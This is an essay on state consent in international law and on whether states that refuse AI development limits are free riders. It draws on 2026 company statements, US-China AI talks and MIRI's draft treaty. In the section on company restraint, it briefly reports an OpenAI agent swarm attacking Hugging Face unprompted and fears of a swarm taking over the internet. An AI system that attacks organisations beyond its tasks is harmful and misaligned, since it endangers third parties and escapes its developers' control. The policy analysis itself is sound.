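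Lefkowitz (2023), in *State Consent and the Legitimacy of International Law*, observes that the belief that consent is central to this legitimacy remains widespread. He argues that a state has a moral duty to obey the law if, and only if, it will do better at realising justice by following the law than by following its own judgment. On his account, consent is useful as a way of making law when it produces rules that pass this test. In a few cases it may also be valuable in itself, as an expression of trust in the international community or one of its institutions.

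If consent is a means to good rules, we can judge a consent requirement by its results. It may improve a treaty, because each government knows things about its own country that others would miss. It may also prevent any effective treaty, in which case the same reasoning counts against it. This argument resembles Guzman's welfare case, but Lefkowitz's standard is justice rather than total gain, so it would not require a poor country to flood its valley merely because richer neighbours would profit more.

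On Lefkowitz's view, Southland can no longer say that its refusal settles every moral question, but this does not show that the treaty binds it. His test concerns the duty to obey law, and the treaty is not yet law for Southland. The test could support changing Article 34 if a different rule would produce more just results. Until the article is changed, the treaty's members would have to rely on customary law, or on moral duties that do not depend on the treaty, to argue that Southland is bound.

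### Reasonable disagreement between democracies

Besson denies that law's authority rests on consent, but she still thinks international law should require it. People who reason carefully and in good faith often disagree about what justice demands, and she expects more disagreement between countries than within them because moral and social outlooks vary more across borders. She argues that international law has authority mainly because it lets states act together despite this disagreement. In her view, a democracy's refusal is an exception to that authority. The rule is still valid and binds other states, but the democracy has no moral duty to obey it.

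Besson argues that requiring a state's consent gives its people an equal voice. Citizens who disagree usually take a vote and expect the losers to accept the result, but she answers that states are not citizens of a world democracy. Majority voting treats people as equals when they have roughly equal stakes in their common decisions, and she thinks people around the world do not yet have such stakes. States are still the only large institutions that people can hold directly to account. If 140 governments could outvote Southland, its citizens would live under a rule made mostly by politicians whom they could never vote out.

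But treating states as equals gives people in small states more influence than people in large ones. Southland's four million citizens can refuse a treaty as effectively as the 400 million citizens of a larger country, so each has a hundred times as much influence over a refusal. Besson admits that this tension between the equality of states and the equality of people is largely irreducible. The referendum also gave no vote to the foreigners whose homes Southland's emissions endanger. They could object to Southland's voters, as Southland does to the 140 governments, that people they cannot hold to account have decided their future.

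Besson considers the objection that her view makes it impossible to provide global public goods. She replies that a democracy's consent need not be selfish, because voters can care about foreigners and states can design institutions that encourage them to. This is true, but it does little to reassure the countries at risk, since a state may not have such institutions even though it could.

Her other reply is more useful. She holds that states already have a moral duty to coordinate on such problems before any of them can claim an exception. Reasonable disagreement may therefore free Southland to reject this treaty, but Southland still has to help find some common approach. That puts it in much the same position as a state with Christiano's qualified immunity.

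Even for a democracy, Besson does not extend the exception to peremptory norms or absolute human rights duties, such as the prohibition of torture, because she thinks democracy itself depends on people's basic equality. For the same reason, she accepts that human rights tribunals may sometimes strike out a state's invalid reservation. A numerical cap on emissions is much harder to present as an absolute duty than a ban on torture, though a critic might try to extend these limits to emissions that destroy people's homes.

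Besson's factual claim against Murphy, that international law never imposes obligations on states without their consent, is harder to defend. She says that even new states can escape existing customs by objecting, although the International Law Association's experts found fairly wide agreement that they cannot. She traces the rules of international organisations back to their founding treaties. This works only if joining an organisation counts as accepting its later decisions. She also points out that soft law, which many writers cite as evidence that consent is declining, mostly consists of informal agreements between states. That is fair for the countries that write such standards, but less so for a country like Vietnam, which has no vote in the Financial Action Task Force's plenary and still suffers when the Task Force lists it.

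### Self-determination and danger to others

A people's right to govern itself includes a right to make mistakes. Raz's theory of authority accounts for this with an "independence condition", under which it is more important on some matters to decide for oneself than to decide well. Parents may know that their adult daughter is choosing the wrong career, but they have no right to choose one for her. Besson applies the condition to states, especially democracies, whose decisions reflect their members' self-government. Pavel describes a related anti-paternalist principle that each state is the best judge of which rules serve its citizens.

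The argument is strongest when a country bears the consequences of its own choices. If Southland bans nuclear power and pays more for electricity as a result, other countries have no good reason to interfere. If it burns coal instead, part of the harm falls on people abroad, who also want to govern themselves and may lose the land they need to do so. Pavel argues that the charge of paternalism does not apply to rules that stop a state from harming others, because such rules are not meant to protect the state from itself.

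Lawyers sometimes distinguish a law of coexistence, which keeps states from interfering with one another, from a law of cooperation, through which they pursue common projects. *The Legitimacy of International Law*, van Rooyen's doctoral thesis, concludes that consent may be necessary for the legitimacy of the law of cooperation. It also proposes an international harm principle to protect third parties from indirect harm. Climate treaties often contain both kinds of rule. A limit on emissions prevents harm, while a fund for clean-energy research is a common project. On this view, Southland could refuse a legal duty to pay into the fund even if fairness gave it a moral reason to contribute, but it would have a much weaker claim to emit as much as it liked.

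One difficulty is that almost everything a government does affects foreigners. A country that subsidises its farmers can ruin farmers elsewhere, and one that raises interest rates can make its neighbours' debts more expensive. If every such effect counted as harm, little would be left of self-determination. Someone has to decide which effects count, and a state that decided alone would be judging its own case.

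Pavel uses this difficulty to argue for common rules. She borrows from Immanuel Kant, who identified three problems for people living without a government. They interpret their rights differently, the stronger ones impose their own interpretation without authority, and nobody can be sure that others will respect his rights if he respects theirs. She thinks states face the same problems, so each state is less secure when all of them are free to refuse any rule. For example, if Southland may refuse all limits on its emissions, upstream countries may refuse all limits on what they put into its rivers.

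Pavel thinks states can solve these problems without a world government, and points to the near-universal compliance with the ozone treaties. Her argument is a good answer to the claim that sovereignty requires unlimited consent, because it shows that states need some rules that none of them can refuse, on matters such as borders, violence and serious pollution. But it does not show that the treaty with 140 members contains the right rules.

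She would discount a state's dissent if the state is unwilling to help make shared rules, or if too few states support its alternative to make it workable. Southland took part in the negotiations, so only the lack of support could count against it. But a plan can be unpopular because it would cost the majority more, not only because it is bad. So the members would need to explain what was wrong with Southland's proposal, as well as show that few states wanted it.

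Self-determination can therefore defeat a claimed obligation when a choice mainly affects the people who make it, but when the choice endangers others, self-determination mostly limits how they may enforce the obligation. Other countries may insist that Southland reduce its emissions, but they should let it choose among a carbon tax, nuclear power and fewer flights, and they have no right to take over its government.

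### Governments that do not speak for their people

Now suppose Southland never held a referendum and the general who rules it rejected the treaty himself. He can hardly claim that his refusal expresses the people's will. On Besson's account, only democratic states may invoke their lack of consent as an exception to the law's authority, so the general could not.

Follesdal points out in *The Significance of State Consent* that if a state's consent binds because it expresses its citizens' autonomy, a dictator's ratification should not be binding. Yet states treat such ratifications as binding, and he thinks they have good reason to when the treaty is crucial for fighting piracy, climate change or human rights violations. Releasing every dictatorship from its treaties would help nobody, including the people living under it.

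Follesdal explains these obligations with a principle of non-manipulation, which forbids a state from harming others by disappointing reasonable expectations that it deliberately created. When the general ratifies a treaty, other governments learn how his country will treat a rule and may spend money on that basis. He would wrong them by going back on the treaty, whether or not he was elected. The principle can also explain some duties without formal consent, such as those of a state that encourages others to begin a vaccination campaign and then backs out, but it gives little basis for objecting to a holdout that announced its refusal at the start.

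Restricting the exception to democracies would let a foreign majority bind the people of Southland, who already have no say at home. Somebody would also have to decide which governments are democratic enough. If democracies decide, they could excuse their own refusals while holding dictatorships to the rule, and dictatorships would have good reason to suspect their motives.

Pavel, by contrast, thinks international law can protect sovereignty under any type of government, since people who live under a dictatorship may one day govern themselves, but it should not protect a government's large-scale abuses of its own citizens. Her example is the Philippines, which left the International Criminal Court when the court began looking into thousands of killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's anti-drug campaign. Duterte was arrested in March 2025 and handed over to the court, which still had jurisdiction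 over crimes allegedly committed while the country was a member. He had won an election, so leaders of democracies can misuse the power to withdraw consent too.

The general has no mandate from his people, which weakens his excuse for refusing, but foreign governments have no mandate from them either. Those governments may still rely on duties that bind every state, such as the duty to prevent serious environmental harm. When they enforce these duties, they have more reason than usual to target the general's own assets rather than impose tariffs, which fall on people who never chose him.

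### Rules written by the strong

The consent rule can also look better if powerful states would write the rules without it. Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, read Krisch's article as expressing a concern that informal institutions are leading to a more hierarchical order that increasingly serves a few powerful states. Besson argues that equal consent helps small and weak states resist such domination. For example, Southland has a small army and a small market, but a treaty cannot bind it until it ratifies.

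The record of the UN Security Council supports this worry. Pavel, who wants to limit consent, reports that the Council enforced rulings of the International Court of Justice against Libya and Nigeria but not against the United States. It also referred Sudan and Libya to the International Criminal Court, while the permanent members used their vetoes to protect themselves and their allies. A small state could reasonably refuse to give such a body more power over it.

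Even so, Pavel calls the protection that consent gives weak states a "mirage". The United States threatened Brazil, India and other countries with reduced access to its market if they did not accept the TRIPS rules on intellectual property. It also asked governments to sign agreements not to hand over American officials and soldiers to the International Criminal Court, and threatened to withdraw aid from those that hesitated. In most national legal systems, a court could cancel a contract signed under this kind of pressure, but international law is more tolerant of it. *Consenting Is Not Willing*, a chapter in *Consenting to International Law*, explains that reluctant consent can still be valid.

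A state that believes a treaty is invalid may also have no forum to hear its complaint. Article 66 of the Vienna Convention provides for courts, arbitrators or conciliators to hear disputes about whether a treaty is valid, but China, Russia, Cuba and several other countries have entered reservations to it, objecting that it did not respect state consent enough. Pavel concludes that they have made other states' consent less secure by protecting their own.

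These cases show that consent protects weak states badly, but not that they would be safer without it. A powerful state that wants Southland's signature has to threaten it or offer it something. Threats can fail and offers cost money. If the powerful state controlled a body that could bind Southland directly, it would need neither threats nor offers.

Pavel recognises that majority voting alone would not solve this. When only white men with property could vote, majority decisions in national legislatures served them at everyone else's expense. She therefore proposes a new version of the Vienna Convention that would first set out states' rights and duties, including duties to accept impartial settlement of disputes and to contribute resources to solving common problems. Majorities or supermajorities would then decide in certain fields, such as climate change and the use of force. The International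 Law Commission would draft the text, states would negotiate and adopt it, and it would at first bind only those that signed. She expects its rules to become customary law binding all states later.

Because the plan respects consent at the beginning, it is weak against the states that matter most. Those that gain from the present rules have little reason to sign, and under current law they could object persistently while the new custom formed. The vote on shipping emissions showed that a large country can threaten other members even in a body that already decides by majority. Voting rights would help Southland only if other countries supported it against such threats.

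Inequality is therefore a good objection to enforcement by a self-appointed group of strong states. It does not cancel Southland's duty to avoid harming others, and a regime could answer it by giving weaker countries real influence over the rules and penalties. The most powerful holdouts can hardly use this objection. The United States may dislike being outvoted by small states, but it does not need a veto to stop them from dominating it.

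### Terms that preserve an advantage

A treaty can apply the same rule to every state and still favour those that are ahead. Suppose the 140 members require every country to halve its emissions per person. A rich country that emits 12 tonnes per person may still emit 6, while a poor country that emits 2 must come down to 1, losing emissions it may need for basic electricity and transport.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty explicitly makes a similar distinction. Only states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, and these are the five permanent members of the Security Council. Every other member must give up nuclear weapons. India has long called this discriminatory and never joined. Countries without advanced AI could make the same complaint about a treaty that halted development while a few others were ahead.

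As under Christiano's test, a state that makes this complaint should be able to say which terms it would accept. The poor country might propose a limit of 3 tonnes per person for everyone. It could then emit one tonne more than it does now, while the rich country would have to cut 9. If the members agreed and the poor country still refused to join, it would need another excuse. But the members could not fairly accuse it of bad faith if they would not discuss the proposal. Besson's conditions for proper consent support the poor country, since they require equal rights to participate and vote as well as freedom from coercion.

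The poor country can show it is serious by staying below 3 tonnes while the talks continue. The treaty's unfairness to poor countries does not give the same defence to a rich country that emits 12 tonnes, because that country, like Northland, would owe large cuts under almost any fairer treaty.

The argument is harder to defend when it is applied to weapons. Even if India was right that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was unfair, its own arsenal endangered neighbours who had not written the treaty. Any unfairness to India was a reason for the five nuclear powers to disarm, and the treaty obliges its members to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. The unfairness was a much weaker reason for India to build more of the weapons that made the inequality dangerous. A state may hold out for better terms, but the risk it imposes on others in the meantime limits how it may do so.

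Negotiators can make unequal terms easier to accept by giving them an end date. The poor country might agree to the halving rule for five years if the rule would then lapse, because the rich country's advantage could not become permanent without a new agreement. But some treaties let a majority extend the term for every member. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members used such a rule to extend it indefinitely. A poor country that feared the same outcome could accept the first five years and insist that any extension would bind it only if it agreed again.

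## Whether states that refuse AI restraint are free riders

A state can free ride only on sacrifices that others are making. By early December 2026, some AI companies had slowed parts of their work, but states had not publicly agreed on any limit on how capable their companies' systems may become.

### Restraint by companies

In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the companies building the most capable AI systems seemed almost to have paused, and that no formal agreement required them to.

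On 12 September the head of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from Anthropic's rival OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

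Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators much the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei also wrote that "pacing" does not mean halting the training of new models. His essay links to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which has the same name as his plan. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

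According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a voluntary White House accord later advocated similar steps for the whole industry. The essay, published on 30 November, proposed a law with speed limits on recursive self-improvement, but still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next flagship model, the most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Smaller research projects continued. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become.

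It is unclear how much the companies are giving up. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the measures to cost it much. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the AI commentator Zvi, welcomed the commitment to independent evaluators but found that companies were giving them less access than promised.

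Even if a company gives up a lot by pausing, the sacrifice is its own. Anthropic's delay may make people in every country slightly safer, but no government ordered it or gave anything up for it. Under the fair-play principle, Anthropic could perhaps ask rival companies to slow down too. But the United States could not cite Anthropic's delay to ask the same of China, especially while the US president opposes limits on AI.

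### Agreements between governments

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). President Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas most researchers reserve it for systems far more capable than people. In announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to create a channel for reporting incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

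Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the more general Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

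If Bessent is right, this understanding is the closest thing to AI restraint between states. It limits how armed forces use AI but leaves companies free to build more capable systems. A third country that let AI order attacks by itself might therefore be taking advantage of American and Chinese restraint, but one that trained a more powerful model would not be, since neither the United States nor China has promised not to do so.

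On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the United States announced that it would require licences to export advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. American chipmakers may lose sales, but the rule does not limit what American AI companies may build. Hart's principle gives a claim only to people who have restricted their own freedom, so these controls do not entitle the United States to demand under it that China hold back.

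For now, then, no state is free riding on a scheme of restraint in AI development, because states have not created one.

### Why governments refuse limits

Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports. He argued that the United States leads in AI and that AI is bringing prosperity, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. In September he had called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

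China's stated objections are mostly about the terms of Amodei's proposal. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that he had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that all parties should work together. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". A government that makes this complaint may be willing to accept limits that are not designed to keep its rival ahead, or it may want to avoid any limits at all. Only an offer of better terms would show which is true.

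Neither government denies that AI is dangerous. Trump said in the same speech that the technology has "some bad elements", and Xi has warned of security risks. But a government can admit a danger and still think the drawbacks of restraint are too great.

### Five developers

A simple model shows when that government would be a free rider. Suppose five states each have one frontier developer, and each developer has an illustrative, independent 5 per cent chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.95⁵, or about 77.4 per cent, so the risk of at least one catastrophe is about 22.6 per cent. If four of the developers stop, the risk falls to 5 per cent.

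The fifth state gains 17.6 percentage points of safety from the others' restraint. It also imposes a 5 per cent risk on four states that would otherwise face none. It is therefore open to both complaints, that it takes a benefit without contributing and that it endangers those who provide it.

Whether the state is a free rider depends on how much it values building frontier AI. Suppose it would accept 7 points of risk to have its own frontier AI, and that this benefit is the same whatever other states do. The table shows the value of the benefit minus the risk the state faces.

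| | The other four build | The other four stop |
|---|---|---|
| This state builds | −15.6 | 2 |
| This state stops | −18.5 | 0 |

In both columns, the state does better by building. If all five reason the same way, each ends up at −15.6, although each would have 0 if everyone stopped. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and it arises whenever the value of building lies between 5 and 22.6 points. A state that valued building at 30 points would prefer the race to a general halt, so it would not be a free rider, however dangerous its choice. A state that valued it at 4 points would stop without any agreement.

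How dangerous each developer is also determines whether AI restraint resembles emissions cuts, where every contribution helps, or a weakest-link good.

| Risk from each developer | Risk if all five build | Risk if only the holdout builds | Holdout's gain from the others' restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.6% | 5% | 17.6 points |
| 50% | 96.9% | 50% | 46.9 points |
| 90% | 99.999% | 90% | 10 points |

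If each developer has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the four states that stop remove most of the danger. If the chance is 90 per cent, they achieve little, because the last developer is likely to cause the catastrophe alone. People who think superintelligence would almost certainly be disastrous therefore have a weak case for calling a holdout a free rider, because it gains little from the others' restraint. Their real complaint is that it endangers everyone.

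The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the risks are independent. Suppose all five developers rely on the same method, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the method has a fatal flaw. The risk of catastrophe is then 5 per cent whether one of them builds or all five do. If four stop, they make nobody safer, so the holdout has no benefit to reciprocate. The real risks are probably partly shared, since companies copy one another's methods but differ in how carefully they apply them.

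### If the holdout takes the lead

The model leaves out what many governments fear most, that a rival will use their restraint to get ahead. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that illiberal states would not keep to an AI treaty, and that other countries would use any American limits to catch up or even race ahead.

Suppose the four states that stop consider domination by the holdout as bad as another 20 points of catastrophe risk. If they stopped, they would face 5 points of real risk and the equivalent of 20 more, a total of 25. If they kept building, they would face 22.6 points and keep the value of their own AI. They would do better to keep building, so the scheme would collapse and the holdout would have nothing to free ride on. This case resembles the earlier example of a weapon that lets its owner dominate the others.

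If the four stopped anyway, the holdout would gain a lead as well as safety. The lead wouldn't necessarily add to what it owes. Restraint is meant to prevent a catastrophe, so the lead is an accidental benefit, and on Cullity's principle accidental benefits don't count towards what someone owes. The four could still complain that the holdout was exploiting them, and they would have good reason to resume building.

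The leading country might lose less from a slowdown than this example assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. It also cites a finding by the think tank IFP that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors. That alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover half of this lead through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

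If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it, according to ChinaTalk's analysis. There is little evidence on how much this learning, known as distillation, helps, and Anthropic claims that new safeguards have already cut the data that others extract from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, the American lead should grow, but a delay would also reduce it more directly, because Chinese companies would depend less on new American releases.

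A follower might therefore lose something when the leader slows down. If China loses the equivalent of 3 points by missing out on American AI models, its gain from American restraint is 3 points smaller than in the model, and so is anything it owes in return.

### A state that races

States have not yet created an AI restraint scheme, so we have to imagine one to apply the fair-play principle. Suppose four of the five states stop building, and 60 states without a frontier developer let inspectors check that nobody is using their data centres to train forbidden models.

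The fifth state, Westland, keeps building. Its government accepts the 5 per cent estimate and values its own AI at 7 points, so it would most like to be the only state building, but prefers a general halt to a general race. It knows what the others have given up and would rather stop than see the scheme collapse. Like Anna, who stays at home while her neighbours maintain the flood bank, Westland owes its share under every version of the principle, as long as the terms are fair. Its share is to stop building, which would still leave it 15.6 points better off than in a general race.

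Westland might reply that the others are probably cheating. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a similar reason from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who continued his work because if he held up training, other companies' models "would develop all the same". While everyone is building, this is a reasonable reply, and nobody who gives it is free riding. In the model, one state that stops alone reduces the risk only from 22.6 to 18.5 per cent. But once inspectors have confirmed that the other four have stopped, Westland can no longer use this excuse.

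### A state that refuses inspection

Midland has no frontier developer, but it has large data centres full of advanced chips, which it rents to foreign companies, and it will not let inspectors in. It gains as much safety from the scheme as any other state, and inspections would burden it far less than a halt burdens the states with developers.

Yet Midland can rightly reply that those states created the danger and, by stopping, have only ceased to threaten everyone else. Finley's exception for schemes that only repair harm their own members caused therefore protects Midland from those states' claim, but not Westland, which helped to create the danger and is still adding to it.

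The 60 states that accept inspection have a stronger claim. They did nothing to cause the danger, and they put up with inspectors so that nobody can move a forbidden project onto their territory. Midland owes them the same cooperation if it values the resulting safety and would accept inspection rather than lose it. Klosko could reach that conclusion even if Midland's government had not thought about that safety, since protection from a worldwide catastrophe is plausibly indispensable.

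Midland's obligations depend on what the scheme needs to work. If Midland had no advanced chips, there would be little to inspect, and demanding full access would be hard to justify. Because it has many, the scheme's members may reasonably ask for some way to check them. Midland could insist that the inspectors come from a neutral country and, to protect commercial secrets, see only how much computing power each customer uses. It would have more reason to refuse a scheme that inspected foreign customers and exempted American companies, as the new chip licences do, because that would look more like protecting American industry than preventing a catastrophe.

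### A state that denies the danger

In the third case, the fifth developer is in Lowland instead of Westland. Lowland keeps building because its government thinks each developer carries a risk of only 0.1 per cent, or about 0.5 per cent for all five. If Lowland values its own AI at 7 points, it prefers the race to a general halt. By Simmons's test it has not accepted the benefit of the others' restraint, so it owes them nothing, just as Boris owes nothing for the flood bank. Lefkowitz reaches the same conclusion even if the estimate is unreasonable, provided it is sincere.

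Under versions of the fair-play principle without an acceptance condition, such as Arneson's and Cullity's, Lowland's obligation depends on whether it is right about the risk. If each developer carries a 5 per cent risk, Lowland gains far more from a general halt than it gives up, and these principles would require it to join on fair terms. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, Lowland gives up more than it gains, and they would not require it to join.

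There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the risk. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Zvi replies that Amodei has not explained why. McBride and Thierer cite research that AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, but they wrote in January 2025, well before the attack on Hugging Face. Christiano could call climate denial irrational because nearly all informed scientists reject it. Informed people still disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, so a low estimate is harder to dismiss. A government's claim that there is no danger at all would be harder to defend, because AI companies themselves now report that their systems have broken into other organisations.

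The test described earlier, offering a treaty that binds nobody until every state joins, could help tell the two governments apart, because Westland should normally accept the treaty and Lowland should reject it.

### Imposed risk

A complaint about imposed risk can be valid even if there is no cooperative scheme and the holdout receives no benefit. A drunk driver wrongs the pedestrians he endangers even if they have done nothing for him, and even if he sincerely believes he is sober. Westland and Lowland each expose every other country to the same danger. On this view, Lowland's mistaken belief might therefore make it less blameworthy, but would not give it a right to continue.

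| Case | Fair play, if a debt requires acceptance | Fair play, if it does not | Imposed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westland accepts the 5% estimate and builds | Owes a halt | Owes a halt | Wrongs the states it endangers |
| Midland refuses inspection of its chips | Owes some form of inspection if it values the scheme | Owes some form of inspection if the scheme needs it | Must stop others from using its chips dangerously |
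| Lowland sincerely denies the danger and builds | Owes nothing | Owes a halt if the danger is large enough | Wrongs the states it endangers, if the danger is real |

Midland's contribution to the risk may be small. If its refusal has a 1 in 10 chance of letting a secret developer operate there, and that developer poses a 5 per cent risk, Midland adds half a percentage point to the risk. Its refusal would do far more harm if it led other countries to refuse inspection too.

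Every country imposes some risks on its neighbours, for example by running nuclear power stations, so the argument needs a threshold. That threshold is easier to reach when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 100 million people. A 5 per cent chance of it means 5 million expected deaths, and even Lowland's own estimate of 0.1 per cent means 100,000. Lowland can therefore be right that it would lose more than it gained from a halt and still owe other countries an explanation of why they should bear this risk. Only a government that puts the danger close to zero avoids that obligation.

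Lowland could reply that its AI will also help other countries. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and a country that develops such cures might save more foreigners than it endangers. But people who never agreed to the risk can object much as Nozick objected to charging people for books thrown into their houses. An unrequested gift seems an even worse reason to endanger people than to bill them. Other countries might accept the exchange, so Lowland has a reason to ask them.

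Another reply is that a careful developer can protect people from careless ones. Amodei expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against badly built AI. If he is right, a careful fifth developer might lower the total risk while the other four are building. Once those four have stopped, there is much less to defend against, so the argument supports at most a small defensive programme aimed at secret projects.

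This complaint doesn't depend on a scheme existing, so it applies to today's leading states as much as to a future holdout. If one state had three of the five developers, it would impose a risk of 14.3 per cent on everyone else. That would not mean the state must stop alone, since the danger from the other developers would continue and it might reasonably fear being dominated. But it would owe other countries serious precautions and a genuine effort to reach an agreement under which everyone could stop. A state that refuses even to discuss limits has a much weaker excuse than one that is building only because negotiations have failed.

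### Fair terms for late developers

A halt can be unfair to states that are behind when it begins. Suppose one state's best system scores 100 on some measure of ability and another's scores 80. If both must stop where they are, the first keeps its advantage for as long as the halt lasts. A common ceiling of 100 would let the second catch up before it had to stop. The ceiling would be as safe as the halt if only systems above 100 are dangerous, but the first state would lose its lead.

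The leader may answer that it gives up the most because it has the most advanced research and the largest AI business, and in the short run that is probably true. But it also keeps the best existing systems, while a late developer gives up its chance of ever building better ones. Simmons would match each state's burden to its share of the benefit. Since a catastrophe would threaten people everywhere, the leader's larger sacrifice does not by itself entitle it to terms that keep it ahead.

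In his September essay, Amodei wants a slowdown that would not sacrifice the United States' lead, and he argues that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Someone who agrees with him could think the American lead helps make restraint safe. But the Chinese government can hardly treat that lead as a shared benefit, and a state that gives something up to preserve its own advantage has a weak claim to the same sacrifice from the state it wants to keep behind. The second essay likewise supports both coordination with China on safety and continued export controls. The United States may have security reasons for those controls, but it would need another argument to show that China owes it restraint in return.

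Late developers also need a say in the rules. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that rules are legitimate only if those expected to comply had some part in shaping them. It points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear inspections were designed for rivals as well as friends, but acknowledges that compliance is harder to check for biological and cyber weapons. A late developer that resisted inspections would not be the first state to do so. Talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

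The remaining issue is who benefits from the AI that a scheme still permits. Suppose that after a halt the permitted systems are worth 4 points a year to the state that owns most of them and 1 point to a state that must rent them. Both are better off than in a race, but the second could reasonably ask for cheaper access, a share of the medical discoveries, or help with building its own permitted systems. The Montreal Protocol's members made a similar bargain when they paid for developing countries to replace ozone-destroying chemicals.

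Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, wants frontier AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He speaks only for himself, though Xi has also presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI. States could meet much of this demand by making permitted models freely available, but they could not release the systems they had agreed to stop building, because inspectors cannot recall the copies once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download.

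## How AI treaty proposals treat states that stay out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has drafted an agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries would probably fail within a couple of years unless they could stop everyone else too.

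MIRI has published three versions of its proposed treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its drafters say they are "not well-versed in international law". The November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues keeps almost the same rules for outsiders but gives the United States and China far more control. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, condenses the paper.

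| | Book's draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Council decisions | Usually by majority | By consensus |
| Mid-sized training runs | The treaty's agency reviews them, and its silence for 30 days counts as approval | Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve them in writing |
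| Amendments | Any member can block them | The council can adopt them alone |

Under the paper's proposal, the United States and China could rewrite the agreement for every other member without asking them. Scher and colleagues answer that this reflects geopolitical realities and keeps the agreement flexible, and they would let the council grow. A government that wants to stop superintelligence could still have good reason not to join on these terms.

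### What members promise about outsiders

Article I bars members from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their territory do so. Members must also "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other members to prevent such development in non-party states, though the draft does not define "reasonable". As MIRI points out in the summary, this duty does not oblige them to enforce the ban on outsiders. A member may therefore decline to join a sanction it disapproves of, but it may not obstruct the members that impose it.

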